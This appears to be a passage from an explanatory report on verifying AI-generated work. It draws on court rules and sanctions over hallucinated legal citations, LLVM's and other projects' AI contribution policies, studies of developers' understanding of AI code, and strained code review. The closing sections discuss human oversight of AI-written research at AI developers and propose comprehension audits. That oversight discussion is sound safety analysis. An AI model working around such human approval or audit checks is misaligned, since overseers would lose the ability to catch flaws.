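If the analyst can have the AI write her reasons, *w* falls to almost nothing for findings she includes, and her threshold returns to 50%, as if the requirement did not exist. The result is worse if the company demands reasons for both decisions, because the AI has already supplied an argument for its finding, but she has to come up with the argument against it herself. Only disagreement then takes effort, so a rule meant to be neutral discourages her from overriding the AI.

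Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. A manager who tries to judge a finding from an analyst's unsourced explanation is in the same position, except that the analyst's name on it may make it more convincing. When the responses also had sources, the ratings were 5.99 for correct answers and 5.44 for wrong ones, so readers who could look something up gave wrong answers slightly less credit.

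The researchers produced those explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. Every response was usable with only minor editing. If an AI will write a justification for a finding whether or not the finding is true, the reader learns nothing about its truth from the fact that a justification exists. In the filter model, *s* and *f* are then equal, so the odds that the finding is correct don't change.

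Before AI, a coherent page of reasons showed at least that someone had spent time on the question. The reasons could still be wrong, but a person who had not looked at the survey would have had trouble writing them. A company that unknowingly relied on this will now receive better-written answers on its old forms, but those answers will be weaker evidence that anyone examined the question.

How much this reduces accuracy is unknown, because none of these experiments had people hand in AI-written reasons as their own. The closest evidence comes from people who read such reasons before deciding, and it suggests that people who hand them in will feel better informed without judging better. The company could easily test this directly by giving two groups of analysts the same findings, some with planted errors, and letting only one group use AI to write the justifications. It would then compare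 how many errors each group let through and how many correct findings each group left out.

Until someone has done that, a reviewer can repeat Kim and colleagues' procedure on a single finding. The head of research asks the AI to justify the claim that customers leave mainly because of price, and then, in a new conversation, the claim that they leave mainly because of outages. If the second answer reads as well as the first, she should ignore both and ask the analyst for something that neither contains, such as the analyst's own count of the survey answers or the outage records of the customers who stayed.

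## Courts and lawyers: rules that a person must verify what AI wrote

Lawyers' findings are unusually easy to check, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a cited judgment exists and what the judge decided. Courts have therefore concentrated on making lawyers open the source, which no AI-written justification can replace. They seldom make lawyers explain in their own words why an argument is right.

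The problem became widely known in June 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over filings that relied on fictitious cases. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, the judge found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court. In 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and managing lawyers must set clear AI policies for their firms.

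### What lawyers must certify

Courts became more specific in 2026. The Sixth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations in a case about a fireworks show. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes the court as saying that no filing should contain a citation, whatever its origin, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May to deal with the same problem.

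The Tenth Circuit posted its new Rule 46.5 in November, and the rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to require that a person verify every citation. If a filer breaks the rule, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the filing, or dismiss the appeal, and it can sanction the signer, the client or both.

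| Court or body | Who must check | What they must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth Circuit | A lawyer, personally | They have read and verified every citation |
| Florida Supreme Court | The filer | The authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | A human | The authorities exist, quotations and citations are accurate, each authority supports its proposition, and the filing complies with rules and ethical duties |
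| Supreme Court of Texas, draft | The signer | The citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| Judge Nina Wang, federal court in Colorado | The filer or another human | Language drafted by AI is accurate and the citations are real |
| State Bar of California, guidance | A lawyer | All AI output is accurate, including analysis and citations |

A lawyer could satisfy most of these requirements without being able to defend her argument. Suppose an AI system drafts a brief arguing that a landlord owes a tenant compensation. The lawyer opens all five judgments cited in the brief, finds the quotations, and confirms that each judgment supports the sentence that cites it. She has still not considered whether a later statute changed the law or whether the tenant's case differs from those five in an important way. The Californian guidance would also require her to review the analysis,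 but she could do that without writing any reasons of her own.

The Tenth Circuit's first draft, proposed in September, also covered the accuracy of the legal analysis, according to The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026). The closest requirement in Baker Botts' summary of the final rule is the narrower one that each authority must support the proposition it is cited for. A promise that the analysis is accurate would be hard to enforce, because a lawyer can offer a defensible reading of the law and still lose. The *National Law Review* article suggests defining accuracy as a defensible reading of the law together with fair treatment of contrary law.

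In Colorado, Thornton Municipal Court's *Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Pleadings, Motions, and While in Court Proceedings* (2026) requires filings to be "accurate, well-reasoned, and grounded in the record". But its grounds for rejecting an apparently AI-generated filing are mostly things a person can look up, such as factual errors, incorrect citations and misrepresented holdings.

Courts may also need written justifications less than other organisations do, because an opponent is paid to attack the argument and a judge can question the lawyer at a hearing. Questioning at a hearing is close to having the broadband analyst answer questions without the AI. But judges decide some appeals from written filings alone, without questioning the lawyer in person.

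### Who has to do the checking

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, decided by a California appeals court in July 2026, a lawyer had added AI-supplied quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them. She thought he had already done so, and the brief went out with fictitious quotations. The court held, in a decision quoted by the American magazine *Reason*, that the plan would have been inappropriate even if she had checked everything, because the lawyer never intended to read the cases himself or have another lawyer read them. It fined him $1,500.

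A paralegal can check whether a quotation appears in a judgment as reliably as a lawyer can. The stronger reason to involve the lawyer is that, having thought about why a point is difficult, he will notice when a quotation supports it too perfectly. In one case, AI supplied quotations that said exactly what a lawyer wanted to prove, including one supposedly from the state's highest court 26 years earlier. The judges thought he should have been suspicious, since he had researched the same issue for the trial and found nothing like them. Understanding an argument can therefore help someone verify it even where no rule requires them to explain it.

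Judge Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) seems to set a different rule, since it allows "the filer or another human" to review the AI's language for accuracy. A paralegal's check would satisfy that wording. However, the order leaves lawyers' other professional duties in place, and in one of her sample certificates counsel reviewed all the authorities themselves.

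Delegating the check to a colleague can also fail. In a Kansas case, one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed off on them without checking. A federal judge fined the four a total of $12,000. Relying on the AI to do the check is the weakest option. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. The clerk had done what a second reviewer should do, but the lawyer treated her warning as a drafting problem that the AI could fix.

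Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools, and the Sixth Circuit has warned that the risk remains with products from trusted legal suppliers.

### Whether existing duties are enough

Critics of the new rules argue that lawyers already had to verify what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that her legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who cites a fabricated case breaks that rule whether a person or an AI invented it.

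In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed the output, including its citations and legal analysis. It dropped the proposal in June 2024. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". In February 2026 the court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, without needing a new rule, for using AI in a brief without verifying the output and for a lack of candour.

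The Tenth Circuit's own decisions also support the critics. The Denver Gazette (2026) reported in February that the court had ordered a lawyer to pay her opponent $1,000 for the legal expense of responding to fake citations, and had said that lawyers have a "fundamental duty" to confirm that the cases they cite exist and support their argument. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026) reported in March that the court had warned all lawyers practising there that their authorities must be real and must "arguably stand for" the points made. The four-part certificate therefore adds very little to what the court already expected.

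Defenders reply that a list of checks tells a hurried lawyer or an untrained litigant what to do, whereas a general duty of reasonable inquiry doesn't. The *National Law Review* article on the Tenth Circuit's proposal makes this argument but concedes that the effect is unproven. The Tenth Circuit also met part of the objection by changing its draft. The September version covered only documents prepared with generative AI, but the final rule applies to every filing, so a lawyer cannot escape it by denying that she used AI, and the court does not have to determine whether she did.

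An error by the Fifth Circuit is an argument for a concrete checklist. The court's notice reminding lawyers of their duties cited a rule about forms for bankruptcy appeals, apparently because someone dropped a digit from the number of the rule on lawyers' conduct. A law firm repeated the error in its own commentary, and the court did not correct it for more than two years, although anyone who opened the cited rule would have seen the mismatch at once. There is no evidence that AI caused the error.

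A certificate's effect on behaviour probably depends on when the lawyer sees it. In the Tenth Circuit, filing itself counts as the certification, so a lawyer who has not read the local rules will see no prompt. Judge Wang requires every filing to include a written statement signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. This resembles the text box that reduced antibiotic prescribing, which clinicians saw when making their decision. However, a firm can paste the statement into its template for briefs, and lawyers then no longer have to stop for it.

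Rules that require only disclosure are even less demanding. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) mentions a federal court in Texas that requires lawyers to certify their use of generative AI on the first page of a brief. The Supreme Court of Illinois advises judges against requiring disclosure because it considers existing professional rules sufficient. According to The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), that advice is not binding, and several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway.

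A duty to review all AI output is also impossible to meet when the AI has sorted more material than anyone could read. Suppose it searches 200,000 emails for evidence and sets most of them aside. The lawyer can read every email she cites, but she can only sample the rest. If she reads 300 random rejected emails and none of them matters, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected emails matter. That could still be almost 2,000 emails, so an accurate certificate would describe the sample and its result instead of claiming a full review.

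### What happens to lawyers who don't check

The main evidence on enforcement comes from a public database of AI hallucination cases kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. Vaquill AI downloaded it in October 2026 and counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money. The sums, which include both fines and orders to pay the other side's fees, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000.

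Fines of this size may not deter a busy lawyer by themselves. Suppose she saves three hours, worth $900, each time she files a brief without checking it. A $3,000 fine outweighs that saving only if she thinks the chance of being fined is above 30%. Some penalties are much harsher. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. But a suspension deters only lawyers who believe they might be caught, and some who cite fake cases seem to believe the cases are real.

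Courts often reduce the penalty for a lawyer who admits the error promptly. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets the baseline, while concealment, delay and shifting the blame often affect how severe the consequences are. Rewarding candour limits the damage once a false citation is in the record, but it also weakens the deterrent against carelessness for lawyers who expect to apologise.

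Opposing parties also have a financial reason to look for errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations it examined were false, and fined the lawyer $10,000. The other side received nothing because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications (Hensley, 2026, *California Appellate Courts Remind Practioners To Avoid Citing AI Hallucinations*).

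Sanctioning a lawyer doesn't always change that lawyer's behaviour. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, Judge Wang sanctioned two defence lawyers after one of them filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations and left the other to check it. A later brief from the same defence team attributed a trial court's decision to the Tenth Circuit and cited it for a point it did not support. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reports that the lawyer said he had checked the citations and used no AI except Westlaw, a legal research service. The judge doubted that human error was the whole explanation.

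### Rising totals and falling quarters

Charlotin records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He includes cases that ended with a warning, but does not try to count every false citation. His total has tripled in less than ten months.

| Date | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | 709 | 482 |
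| June 2026 | 1,600 | 1,116 |
| September 2026 | 2,046 | 1,397 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |

Yet Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports Charlotin's finding that cases have decreased this year. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, is more precise and reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. A running total keeps growing even when fewer cases arrive each quarter. If 600 arrived in the first quarter, 500 in the second and 375 in the third, the total would rise by 1,475, which is exactly the increase between December and October. (The quarterly figures here are invented.)

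Cases also enter the database some time after they are decided. In December 2025 it held 482 American cases from all years. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) later gave 526 for 2025 alone, so some of the entries added in 2026 were probably older decisions. This delay makes the count for the latest quarter too low until Charlotin catches up, but it is less likely to explain a fall that began in the spring.

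Both counts are already higher for 2026 than for all of 2025. Legal Reader gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, and Vaquill AI's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 by mid-October 2026. Cases most likely peaked early in 2026 and then declined from a very high level.

Even a real decline in recorded cases might not mean fewer false citations. Judges may now ignore errors they would once have written about, and nobody knows how many errors go unnoticed or how many filings used AI. If the use of AI in filings rose while cases fell, the care taken by lawyers and litigants, or the accuracy of their tools, improved more than the fall in cases suggests.

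### Rules, better models or greater awareness

Charlotin attributes the decline to greater awareness and better models. The newest rules are very unlikely to have caused it, since Florida acted only in late May and the Tenth Circuit's rule was not yet in force, but older requirements might have contributed. The National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) counts at least 300 judges who had adopted AI orders or local rules by the end of 2025. It argues that certification rules "change paperwork, not practice", because fabrication cases multiplied while judges were issuing these rules. But AI use was also spreading, and cases might have multiplied faster without the orders.

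Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough test of whether professional discipline caused the improvement. Discipline applies only to lawyers, whereas better models should help both groups, so if discipline were the main cause, lawyers' share of the cases should shrink. Their share has barely moved, from about 39% of American entries for 2025 (207 of 526) to about 39% of all American entries by October 2026 (587 of 1,492). This is only weak evidence for causes that affect both groups, because the two 2025 figures come from counts made months apart, lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other litigants, and many court orders bind both groups.

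People representing themselves account for 59% of the American entries. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* counts at least 38 British decisions, 21 involving people without a lawyer and 10 involving lawyers. Many self-represented people don't know that AI can invent a case and can't afford a commercial database, so a certificate may require a check they don't know how to make. They can still face severe consequences. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit rejected a self-represented man's appeal and gave his misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing it.

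Judge Wang's certificate didn't keep inaccurate citations out of her court. In September 2026, ten months after her order took effect, she struck objections filed by Antonio Miller, who was suing Colorado's revenue department without a lawyer. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) reports that some of his citations named the wrong court, while others cited real cases correctly but misdescribed them, in one instance stating the opposite of the actual outcome.

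The evidence on models is less reassuring than Charlotin's explanation implies. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is from late 2025, so the test cannot show whether the models people used during 2026 did better.

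Even the lowest of these rates produces many defective briefs. If errors are independent and a brief contains 20 citations, the chance of at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0123)²⁰, or about 22%.

At 6.57% it is about 74%. Newer models also put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to check.

The effect of rules is hard to separate from the effect of awareness, because lawyers who have never read a rule can still learn from a widely reported fine imposed under it. A better test would compare judges who require certificates with judges in the same court who do not. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, the two groups should receive similar filings, and researchers could check a sample of citations from each instead of waiting for someone to complain.

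### Links, copies and automatic checks

Some lawyers would rather courts demand something that a careless filer cannot easily supply. The *National Law Review* article that criticised certificates proposes requiring a link from every citation to an official source or reputable database. A lawyer looking for a link to an invented case would discover that the case does not exist. New York's Commercial Division has let judges require such links since 2020, so the idea is workable.

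Requiring links would mainly prevent fabricated citations. In an analysis of 3,609 documented errors that Legal Reader summarises, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. The proposed rule also exempts people representing themselves unless the court orders otherwise. If lawyers account for 39% of the errors and their errors follow the same breakdown, links would directly prevent only about a fifth of the total. Links would also make the other errors easier to find, because the judge and the opponent could open the text with one click.

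The other *National Law Review* proposal would have lawyers file a copy of every cited case, so that the court's software could match copies to citations and reject incomplete filings. Its author, Ryan Walter, argues that a hallucinated case could never pass because it has no text, but a fake opinion in *Mata* did have text. The judge attached a copy to his ruling, and UNC Law Library recounts that the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly loaded the full text as though it were real, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Both databases have also sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation. A matching system would therefore have to obtain each case's text from the court that supposedly issued it and compare case names as well as citation numbers.

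Software can also check citations without a copy from the lawyer. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from old appeal briefs, added some AI-written descriptions of judgments, and had AI systems search legal databases for mistakes. The best system, using GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors. It reliably found cases that did not exist and names that did not match, and it caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports an earlier set of results and attributes that weakness to free databases often leaving out the official page numbers.

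The system also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. Since it caught 84.4% of the errors, this implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors, because the system found more than ten mistakes that the human authors had missed. But about a quarter of the citations in the test contained a planted error. Fewer citations are wrong in ordinary briefs, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false, and a court that automatically rejected flagged filings would turn away many sound ones.

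Automatic checking is safer when it warns the lawyer before filing, while there is still time to open the case. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings at or before submission, and publish opinions free of charge in official form so that people without subscriptions can check too. In Canada, the free database CanLII already covers most court opinions, so it is reasonable to expect even an unrepresented person to confirm that a case exists. CanLII does not allow automated agents to search it, so a person in Canada who receives a warning has to open the judgment and read it.

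## Software projects and AI developers: understanding what the AI produced

A lawyer can check a doubtful citation by opening the judgment, but AI-generated code has no such source to look up. A programmer who doubts it can run it or read it until she sees why it works. Some software projects therefore ask the responsible person to understand the work, which courts seldom demand.

### LLVM's conditions

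LLVM makes a compiler, the kind of program that translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. Volunteers and company employees propose changes to it in pull requests, which the project's maintainers review before merging them. Under its 2026 policy, contributors may use any AI tool they like, provided that they do the following:

1. The contributor reads and reviews everything the language model produced before asking anyone else to look at it.
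2. She decides whether the change is good enough to justify a maintainer's time.
3. She submits it as its author and is fully accountable for it.
4. She labels the change if it contains a substantial amount of AI-generated material, for example with an "Assisted-by" line.
5. She answers reviewers' questions about it.

LLVM also strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions of changes, including any open questions. The same conditions apply to design proposals, bug reports and comments on other people's work. Agents may not post anything without human approval, and nobody may use AI on the easy tasks the project sets aside for newcomers to learn from.

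The policy's main purpose is to protect reviewers' time. Its drafter wrote in the discussion thread *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* that contributors should never have to say "I don't know, an LLM did it". Suppose a change used to take ten hours to write and one hour to review. If AI cuts the writing to ten minutes, a contributor can send 60 changes in the ten hours that one used to take, and the maintainers need 60 hours to review them. Maintainers used to review almost anything, because someone who took the trouble to write a change might become a long-term contributor, but a submission is now much weaker evidence of that.

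LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. A maintainer can therefore turn away a correct change. In the standard reply, the maintainer asks the contributor to explain why the change is valuable enough to review, and moderators can lock the conversation if she does not improve the change. Showing that a change is worth reviewing is different from explaining why the code is right, so a contributor who understands her code perfectly may still be unable to do it.

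In the thread, one participant thought the draft was too restrictive and wanted a set procedure for exempting tools that do small, repetitive maintenance. Others replied that the large number of poorly understood submissions was the urgent problem and that exemptions could wait. The project has since approved an exemption for a bot that helps maintain some of its build files.

Another participant pointed out that a contributor could paste reviewers' questions into a language model and post its answers as her own, which would waste more of the reviewers' time than admitting she didn't know. The final policy discourages passing feedback to a model, but a maintainer cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a reply. Accountability is also weaker in an open project than in a company. Someone else in the thread observed that an employer can dismiss a person who misuses AI, but an open project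 takes submissions from the general public.

### Labels, bans and second reviewers

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) reports different rules at two other projects: the Linux kernel community requires contributors to tag AI-assisted work, while the Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions. A tag discloses that AI was used but does not by itself show that the contributor understands the work.

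Rust's ban on vibe coding may be closer to LLVM's policy than it sounds. Michels and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition, under which a person who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is not vibe coding, even if a language model wrote all of it. If Rust's maintainers use the term the same way, both projects exclude code that nobody has read. LLVM's policy is easier to enforce, because maintainers can ask contributors about their code but cannot see how they produced it.

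The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports judging the contributor's work rather than the AI tool they used. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, closed a programme that paid people for reporting security flaws because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up the maintainers' time. But he has praised AI, when used by skilled people, for finding deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools had all missed.

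Amazon adopted two-person review after failures. This adds other people's judgement but does not require the author to understand the code better. How much it helps depends on how well reviewers can find errors in code they did not write.

### Finding errors in code one has prompted

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person received three small Java programming tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one by themselves and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They did not tell participants that a test of understanding would follow, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

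The researchers then planted four errors in each program the participant had produced, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors without running the code.

| | Wrote it themselves | Produced it with the chatbot | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
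| Time per error found, adjusted for other factors | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The chatbot still saved time overall. Participants needed about 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot, so the extra half-minute of searching hardly mattered. The main drawback was that they missed 20% of the errors in the chatbot's code, compared with 11.5% of those in their own.

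These figures help explain why LLVM makes the contributor read the code first. A reviewer reading the code for the first time misses about 33% of the errors. If the contributor has already checked code she prompted an AI to write, missing 20% of the errors, and the two make independent mistakes, only 0.20 × 0.331, or about 6.6%, get past both. If she wrote the code herself, about 3.8% do. Whether she reads the code therefore matters far more than whether she wrote it. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors, and reviewers do not usually know that a program contains any.

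Oertel and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment may have partly measured recall. The planted errors altered code that had previously worked, so participants could notice a difference from what they remembered. Participants said they had remembered the original in 59.3% of the cases they caught in their own code and 34.3% of those they caught in the chatbot's. A mistake made by the AI itself would already be in the version the person accepted, so remembering that version would not expose it.

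Participants who copied more of the task description into their chatbot prompts, and kept more of the generated code, took longer to find each error. Screen recordings showed similar amounts of checking in both conditions, so participants did not use the time they saved to test more. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of the two programs, 18 gave both the same score, so a company cannot rely on developers to report that they have lost track of how their code works.

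The earlier studies that Oertel and colleagues review had mostly similar results. In an experiment with 52 developers learning an unfamiliar code library, those with AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. A study with 21 participants found no major difference. In another, 54 students built websites using either a chatbot or a coding agent, which writes and changes files by itself. Those who used the agent remembered much less about their own code. The gap in understanding may therefore be wider among professionals who use agents on large systems than among people who chat with a small model about one Java method.

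### Accepting code before anyone can explain it

Small test programs do not show what happens when a team keeps adding code for months. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents, most of whom also use them in their daily work. One had written no code himself in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them.

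Lyu and colleagues call the result comprehension debt. A team accepts code before its developers can explain, change or maintain it safely, and puts off understanding it. The interviewees were often aware of this. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said, adding that he had no choice but to keep moving. A developer in this position can honestly sign for the code, knowing he will have to answer for it, without being able to give any reason why it is correct.

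Some teams handle bugs in such code by asking the AI to diagnose and fix them, then rerunning their tests. In a follow-up survey, only 53.9% of the practitioners who rated this approach considered it effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the study. The approach keeps the software working for now, but the developers don't get better at judging the AI's fixes.

Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, found similar habits in diaries that 207 students kept during an eight-week course. Problems often appeared only when students had to change code that had worked earlier in the project. One student discovered that they struggled with even the simplest syntax. Telling such students to verify the AI's output would not have helped much, because they lacked the knowledge to do so, which was why they had turned to AI. One student responded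 by rewriting generated code and making sure it made sense before using it. The diaries show that these problems occur, but not how often.

One interviewee saw nothing new in this. When compilers appeared, he said, programmers wanted to check the machine code, and most eventually stopped. But a compiler translates a language with precise rules, and people at projects like LLVM examine compilers closely so that others do not have to read the output. A request in English can usually be met by many different programs, only some of which do what the person wanted. The comparison gives developers a reason to trust coding agents once someone has established that their output is reliable, which has not happened yet for most of the tasks people give them.

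### More changes than reviewers can read

Even a team that wants to understand every change may not have time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI explains only part of that increase. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase.

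The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more active developers, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because there were about 310 pull requests afterwards for every 100 before. If the shares in the table apply to the same months, the number with a comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more substantive reviewing than before. But most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

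He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not grow, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%.

These measures would miss many defects, because a developer undoes a change only after someone notices that it is faulty. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 30 defects and people notice 20, so they undo 2% of the changes. Later, 3,100 changes contain 155 defects and people notice 62. They still undo 2%, but the number of unnoticed defects has risen from 10 to 93. These figures are invented, and nothing shows that this happened at the company, but a flat rate cannot rule it out, especially when fewer people are looking for defects. He et al.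 acknowledge the same limitation.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers still cared. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author, AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The company's target probably did not encourage this care, since it counted merged pull requests and did not measure how well anyone had examined them.

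Open-source AI projects show a similar strain. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, for nearly three times as much code, though this estimate is rough because it combines a median with pooled rates. Cleaner code might also need fewer comments, but the pattern is consistent with reviewers' time not growing in step with their workload.

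### What AI developers ask of their own staff

AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. That figure does not measure how much of the code a person reviewed.

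Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". This approval is sign-off, and as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can give it without understanding the output.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption by companies and placed Anthropic at the third. At that stage, according to Bodkin and colleagues, automatic systems review the code and people step in only for exceptions. OpenAI publishes how often its researchers have to intervene in an agent's task, but the figure does not separate cases where a researcher read the code and found a flaw from cases where she intervened only because the program crashed. Neither company has said at what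 level of its published measures it would limit the use of AI in research.

Some employees say they have lost track of what the AI produced. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for reasons the employee does not understand. Neither company publishes a measure of staff understanding that would show how typical these two are among thousands of employees.

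In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, called for no AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. Their claim goes too far if approval is meant to settle who is responsible, since a named approver can still answer for the decision. It is much more persuasive if approval is meant to stop a flawed change from reaching the next model, because an approver who didn't understand the change would have no way to recognise the flaw.

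They propose to test understanding directly with what they call comprehension audits:

1. Auditors with technical expertise choose a piece of research or engineering, partly at random, and study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. The contributors explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers.
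4. The auditors grade the contributors' collective understanding. At least one person must be able to explain each important part, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.
5. If the contributors fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it.

This resembles LLVM's questions to contributors, except that the questions are asked face to face and failure has a consequence for the organisation. The proposal forbids disciplining individuals for a poor result, which partly addresses Elish's worry about blaming the nearest human.

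Auditors could discover a widespread problem by checking a random sample of contributions. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. But finding one failure does not show how common failures are. A rare gap in understanding could also be in the most dangerous part of the system, so the auditors would choose some contributions for their importance.

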